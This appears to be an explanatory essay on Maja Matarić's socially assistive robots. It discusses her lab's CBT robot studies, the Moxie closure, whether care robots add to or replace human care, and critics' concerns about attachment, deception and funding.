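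The team also excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on a standard depression questionnaire, a score that indicates moderately severe or severe depression. After consulting the university's ethics board, they judged that an untested system would put these students at unnecessary risk. Everyone else saw the number of the student health helpline at the end of each session.

Excluding severely depressed people was the responsible choice, but it means the study cannot show whether the system is safe for them. Even some of the students who took part, in both the robot and chatbot groups, said dwelling on their problems had left them feeling worse. A company selling such a robot to the public could not assume that only people with milder symptoms would use it.

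### When the company closes

A robot can also let people down after it has helped them. Embodied, which Matarić co-founded, made a robot, Moxie, to teach children social and emotional skills. According to Gizmodo, the company marketed the $799 robot to children aged 5 to 10 as a trusted companion. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. Matarić had left her role as its chief science officer six years earlier.

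Embodied's *Closing FAQs* blamed its closure on an investor who withdrew at the last minute. Moxie depended on the company's online servers, so it would stop working when they did, possibly within days. Embodied offered no refunds, though it said it would try to prioritize recent buyers if it sold the business. It promised to delete personal data when the company dissolved. But families who had trusted Embodied with a child's conversations could not know who would end up with them, because if someone bought the company first, the data would go to the new owner, who would decide how to use it within the law and its own privacy policy.

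Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who people hold responsible for the children's distress, describes videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) examined the company's announcements and users' reactions online. They found that parents had to comfort the children, explain what had happened and deal with the technology. In their view, companies put far more care into a child's first meetings with a robot than into the last ones.

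Embodied later told owners, in its *OpenMoxie Release*, that they could keep Moxie running with software in their own homes. Unless they installed a final update and set up the new software, the robot would stop working when the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. This was much better than nothing, but it came after the announcement had upset families, and it depended on a parent who could follow the instructions.

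Companies could plan how they will end the service before they sell the first robot. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of people with AI companions, found that users who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. A company could give families time for a last conversation and, while it still has staff to help them, release the software for running the robot at home.

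Matarić's test does not cover this kind of failure. A robot that helps a child gives the child more reason to become attached, so losing it may hurt more. She did tell Wessling that commercial incentives often don't match the needs of the people she wants to serve. Her lab's open-source Blossom depends less on a single manufacturer. But in the CBT study its words came from OpenAI and its voice from Amazon, so even a student who had built the robot at home would have needed both companies to keep it talking.

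## Do these robots add to human care or replace it?

Matarić argues that these robots add to human care. She made the case in "Socially assistive robotics: Human augmentation versus automation", a 2017 article in *Science Robotics*, and has made similar points in interviews since.

Matarić sees automation and augmentation as two ends of a spectrum. Automation, she told the California Science Center, takes the person out of the work, as when a factory robot assembles parts that a worker used to assemble. Augmentation makes people better at doing their own work. For example, a robot might encourage someone with depression, or help someone relearn to use an injured arm and go back to their job. She says most robots end up near the automation end because people build them to make some process faster and cheaper.

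She likes to illustrate this with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. She owns one and has nothing against it, but a clean floor is little help to someone who can't face getting out of bed. She wants to build a robot that makes that person want to get up.

A robot that took over the coaching in stroke therapy would augment the patient's efforts, because only the patient can do the exercises, but it would also automate part of the therapist's job. Whether it added to human care would depend on whether a therapist would otherwise have been there, which the robot's design doesn't determine.

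### Why use robots for care at all?

Matarić told Wessling that her work had never claimed that robots are better than people. In a pandemic-era interview with Psychotherapy Networker, she said that humans "will always be better at therapy".

"Always" now looks too strong. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that, after 12 weeks, distressed university students who used a conversational AI were less anxious than those in face-to-face group therapy. The AI was not a robot, and group therapy doesn't offer a therapist's undivided attention. The investigators, quoted by Psychiatric News, thought the AI was probably best used alongside other treatment or as an early intervention. Still, this is one direct comparison in which the human-led treatment did worse. Matarić's case for augmentation still holds, since people may want a therapist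 even if a program does better on an anxiety scale.

Matarić also claims that robots are needed because society undervalues care work and too few people do it. Wessling's article reports that 400,000 workers had left nursing homes and assisted living since January 2020, while 10,000 Americans turned 65 every day. Matarić told Wessling that if people were properly trained and rewarded for looking after others, "then we would not need robots to do it." ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a worsening shortage of home care aides, which it attributes to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads.

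If low pay causes the shortage, higher pay is an obvious remedy, and cheap robots could make it easier for governments and care companies to delay raising it. Matarić does not want that to happen, and she told the California Science Center that the whole structure of society has to change so that care work is valued and care workers are trained and paid.

But in the same interview she said that even then "there will still be room for machines to help us". This third claim seems to conflict with what she later told Wessling. One way to reconcile them is that better pay would remove the need for robots to replace missing staff, but people would still need help practising when no therapist is there. Matarić made roughly this point to Psychotherapy Networker, saying that someone with autism or serious depression needs extra help even after several hours a day with a therapist. This is a sounder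 argument for her robots than the staff shortage, because it would hold even in a society that treated care workers well.

### Changing the beds

Matarić told the California Science Center about nursing-home workers who enjoy painting a resident's nails. This calms the resident and makes her smile, but the workers can't do it because they have to change all the beds. Matarić said robots should change the beds so that the workers have time to paint nails.

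A robot can automate work and still be good for care. This one would take over a job completely, which Matarić contrasts with augmentation, but residents might get more human attention as a result. The outcome depends on whether the home uses the time saved to give workers an extra hour with residents or to employ fewer workers.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and his co-author Linda Sparrow predicted in 2006 that aged-care homes would use robots to replace human care. They argued that even if robots took over only the practical chores, economic pressure would probably leave older people with less human contact. They also thought almost every task in aged care has a social side. For example, the worker who changes the bed may be the only person the resident talks to that morning.

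In Japan, where the government has promoted care robots for years, the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that adopting robots led nursing homes to employ more care workers and nurses, on flexible contracts, and made staff easier to keep. They used regional differences in robot subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload. But the research was largely about machines that help staff move or monitor residents, so it is weak evidence about robots that talk. A larger staff also doesn't necessarily mean that residents got more company.

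The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at one Japanese care home try out a lifting machine, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. Paro and Pepper are much closer to Matarić's kind of robot. Wright found that the machines created work for staff, who had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents and watch over them. Staff gave up on the lifting machine within days. The study covered one home and robots from the 2010s, so it doesn't show how newer ones would do, but it is a reason not to assume that a robot saves anyone time.

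Sometimes there is no worker to replace. ABC News reports on Brenda and Brian Marquis, a disabled couple in New Hampshire who could not find enough home care. They now have a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing. It asks Brian, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, shows him a workout video and reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. This is very close to what Matarić means by filling a gap in care.

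Yet Momotaz Begum, who leads that laboratory, finds tabletop companions too limited, because a caregiver "actually does way more than social companionship." Matarić's own account of Alzheimer's care supports Begum, since it describes patients who may become violent and who need someone to get them out of bed, take them to the toilet and change their sheets. A small talking robot cannot do any of this. The staff shortage is therefore a better argument for robots that do physical work than for the ones Matarić builds.

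### "You are a therapist"

"We don't call these robot therapists," Matarić told Psychotherapy Networker. In *Robotics Medal and Rising Star winners reflect on their work*, a March 2026 article from The Robot Report, she said the robot in her current clinical trial helps students practise CBT skills and does not act as a therapist.

However, her lab had earlier told its language model that it was a therapist. Kian and colleagues print the instructions they gave GPT-3.5 for the 15-day study of robots, chatbots and worksheets. For one exercise, they wrote "You are a therapist who uses coping strategies to help your patient", and the instruction for the other exercise was almost the same. They also told the filter that checked the model's replies to judge advice "given by the therapist".

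This may have been just a practical shortcut, since giving a language model a role is an easy way to get the right tone and questions. But the team also chose its exercises partly by how closely the test conversations resembled a session led by a therapist, so they wanted the resemblance. It may also have had side effects. Some students thought the model remembered them because it said "Let's talk about this next time", which a therapist might say at the end of a session.

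The lab's newer system, built for the research programme behind the present trial, is closer to Matarić's description. Kian and colleagues explain that each exercise is a module with its own fixed sequence of steps. Several, such as paced breathing and muscle relaxation, need little conversation. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, writes the dialogue when an exercise needs it. The wording of its revised instructions would show whether the model still plays a therapist.

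A robot's role also depends on who else is helping the student. Clinical Trials Finder's *Personalized AI-Driven Models in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety* presents the trial as a response to many students' failure to do their exercises between therapy sessions. But the entry's criteria require the 140 participants to have only at least mild symptoms of anxiety, no more than a minimal risk of suicide, and Wi-Fi at home, not a therapist. The robot helps students in therapy with their homework, but it may be the only treatment for those without a therapist.

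It would also take up a good deal of that student's week. In *Advance Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Tools*, a recruitment notice for a six-week study of the robot, Ignatova (2026) asks for four or five 30-to-45-minute sessions a week. That is between two and nearly four hours a week, while a therapist might see a student for one. Where counselling services have long queues, this could still be much better than nothing. But the robot would then be a substitute for care the student can't get, so calling it a "supplement" is misleading.

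People who use a robot may see it differently from those who study it. Erin Reilly, a psychologist who tested a robot called Jibo with veterans in chronic pain, told Psychotherapy Networker that such robots extend therapy, like a book that a therapist sends home with a patient. But one of the veterans described Jibo as "like a mini version of my therapist".

### Relying on the robot

Matarić shares one of her critics' main worries. She told *Communications of the ACM* that intelligent agents could leave vulnerable people even lonelier, because others will tell them to "just rely on their agent." In *Using Robots to Augment (not Replace) People in Therapeutic Settings*, Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2011) had already called the loss of human contact a significant risk. They were particularly concerned about older people in nursing homes and children with developmental disorders, two of the groups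 that therapeutic robotics researchers studied most.

Sharkey and Sharkey have raised the same concern about robots that help with daily tasks, monitor people's health or keep them company. They have also warned that such robots could take away older people's privacy and control over their lives, or treat them like children.

Matarić says agents should connect people with each other. In her view, the choice can't be between talking to an agent and talking to a human. "It has to be human-human-agent," she says. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) similarly proposes that robots act as mediators and help people with health conditions manage their social lives.

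Some of her lab's work with autistic children supports human contact. Chaffee (2017) reports in *A future with robots as companions could be closer than you think* that a robot can give these children something to talk about with their peers. Kiwi's social lessons were meant to prepare children to play with other children. The CBT system supports human contact less clearly, because a student works through the exercises alone with a robot and a laptop. Students told the robot more about their feelings as the weeks went on, which could be good practice for opening up to a friend or could take the place of doing so.

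Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT who studies people's relationships with technology, objects that people form a bond with a robot that cannot return it. Her objection would apply even if robots never reduced anyone's human contact. In a 2009 remark that Psychotherapy Networker quotes, she asked what human purposes these attachments serve and accused the field of "dealing in deception about what is fundamentally human".

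Matarić's explanation of why robots work makes this objection harder to dismiss. She told the California Science Center that people do things because they care whether someone else cares about them and is paying attention. A robot can detect that a patient has lifted an arm, but it doesn't care about the patient. If its encouragement works because the patient feels cared for, it works through a false impression. One of Reilly's veterans said of Jibo, "I feel like it really cares about me".

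Matarić has replies to parts of this. She told Medrano, in *Futuristic Robot Helpers Can Influence Human Behavior*, that robots are "never going to be like people", and that this should never be the goal. Medrano also reports that people feel less embarrassed in front of a machine than a human carer, and less guilty about asking it for help, because they know it's a machine. People can also be moved by a film character without being deceived about what it is. Matarić would also say that the alternative to a robot is often nobody at all, since she set out to create social partners for people who had no human ones.

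That last reply is strong for a lonely person whose family and friends have died, but weaker if the remaining relatives visit less because the robot is there. Turkle's objection is much more serious for a robot sold as a friend than for one that counts repetitions and says "well done".

### Who pays for them?

Matarić thinks the market neglects her kind of robot. She told Communications of the ACM that most of the money in robotics has gone to machines that handle objects, because investors want to automate manufacturing. She also said that the National Science Foundation has a tiny budget for work like hers, and that the National Institutes of Health, which funds her CBT trial, very rarely pays for such technology.

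Even in health robotics, companies prefer groups with money to spend. Matarić told Wessling that much of what her lab had learned from stroke patients also applied to children with cerebral palsy, but that these children get too little attention because they are "not quite a market". An employer saves wages when a robot replaces a factory worker, but it is much less obvious who would pay for a robot that gets a child to practise moving a hand, even though it may be worth a great deal to the family.

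When Matarić spoke to Chaffee in 2017, Embodied, the company she had co-founded, planned to start testing its first consumer robot within a year. She told Medrano that the home market would probably be the most profitable and might grow fastest, but was arguably the hardest to do well. During the pandemic she told the California Science Center that the technology was ready and that more products would start to come out in "two, three years", adding that she was always an optimist.

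Some products did come out, but the market is still small and fragile. Embodied's Moxie reached homes before the company closed.

ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot for older adults, is available in 2026. It talks, swivels, lights up and reminds people to take their medicine. According to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, it costs $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, or $970 for the first year. That is more than twice what it costs to build Blossom, the robot from Matarić's lab. But public agencies in several American states give ElliQ to older people free through a pilot project, so its spread doesn't show how many would buy it themselves. Researchers are still studying what it can do for health, and in October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting older adults for a study of whether ElliQ could help them manage their health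 at home (UTMB, 2026).

ElliQ partly fits what Matarić means by "human-human-agent". Users can name people for the robot to contact about their progress, and one owner, Dena Divelbiss, told AARP that she had met new people since getting hers. One happy owner is weak evidence, and a company that charges by the month has a reason to make the robot hard to give up, whether or not it brings its owner closer to other people. A public agency has more freedom to care about those relationships. Before renewing its contract, it could ask whether people with the robots see more of their friends and families than they used to.
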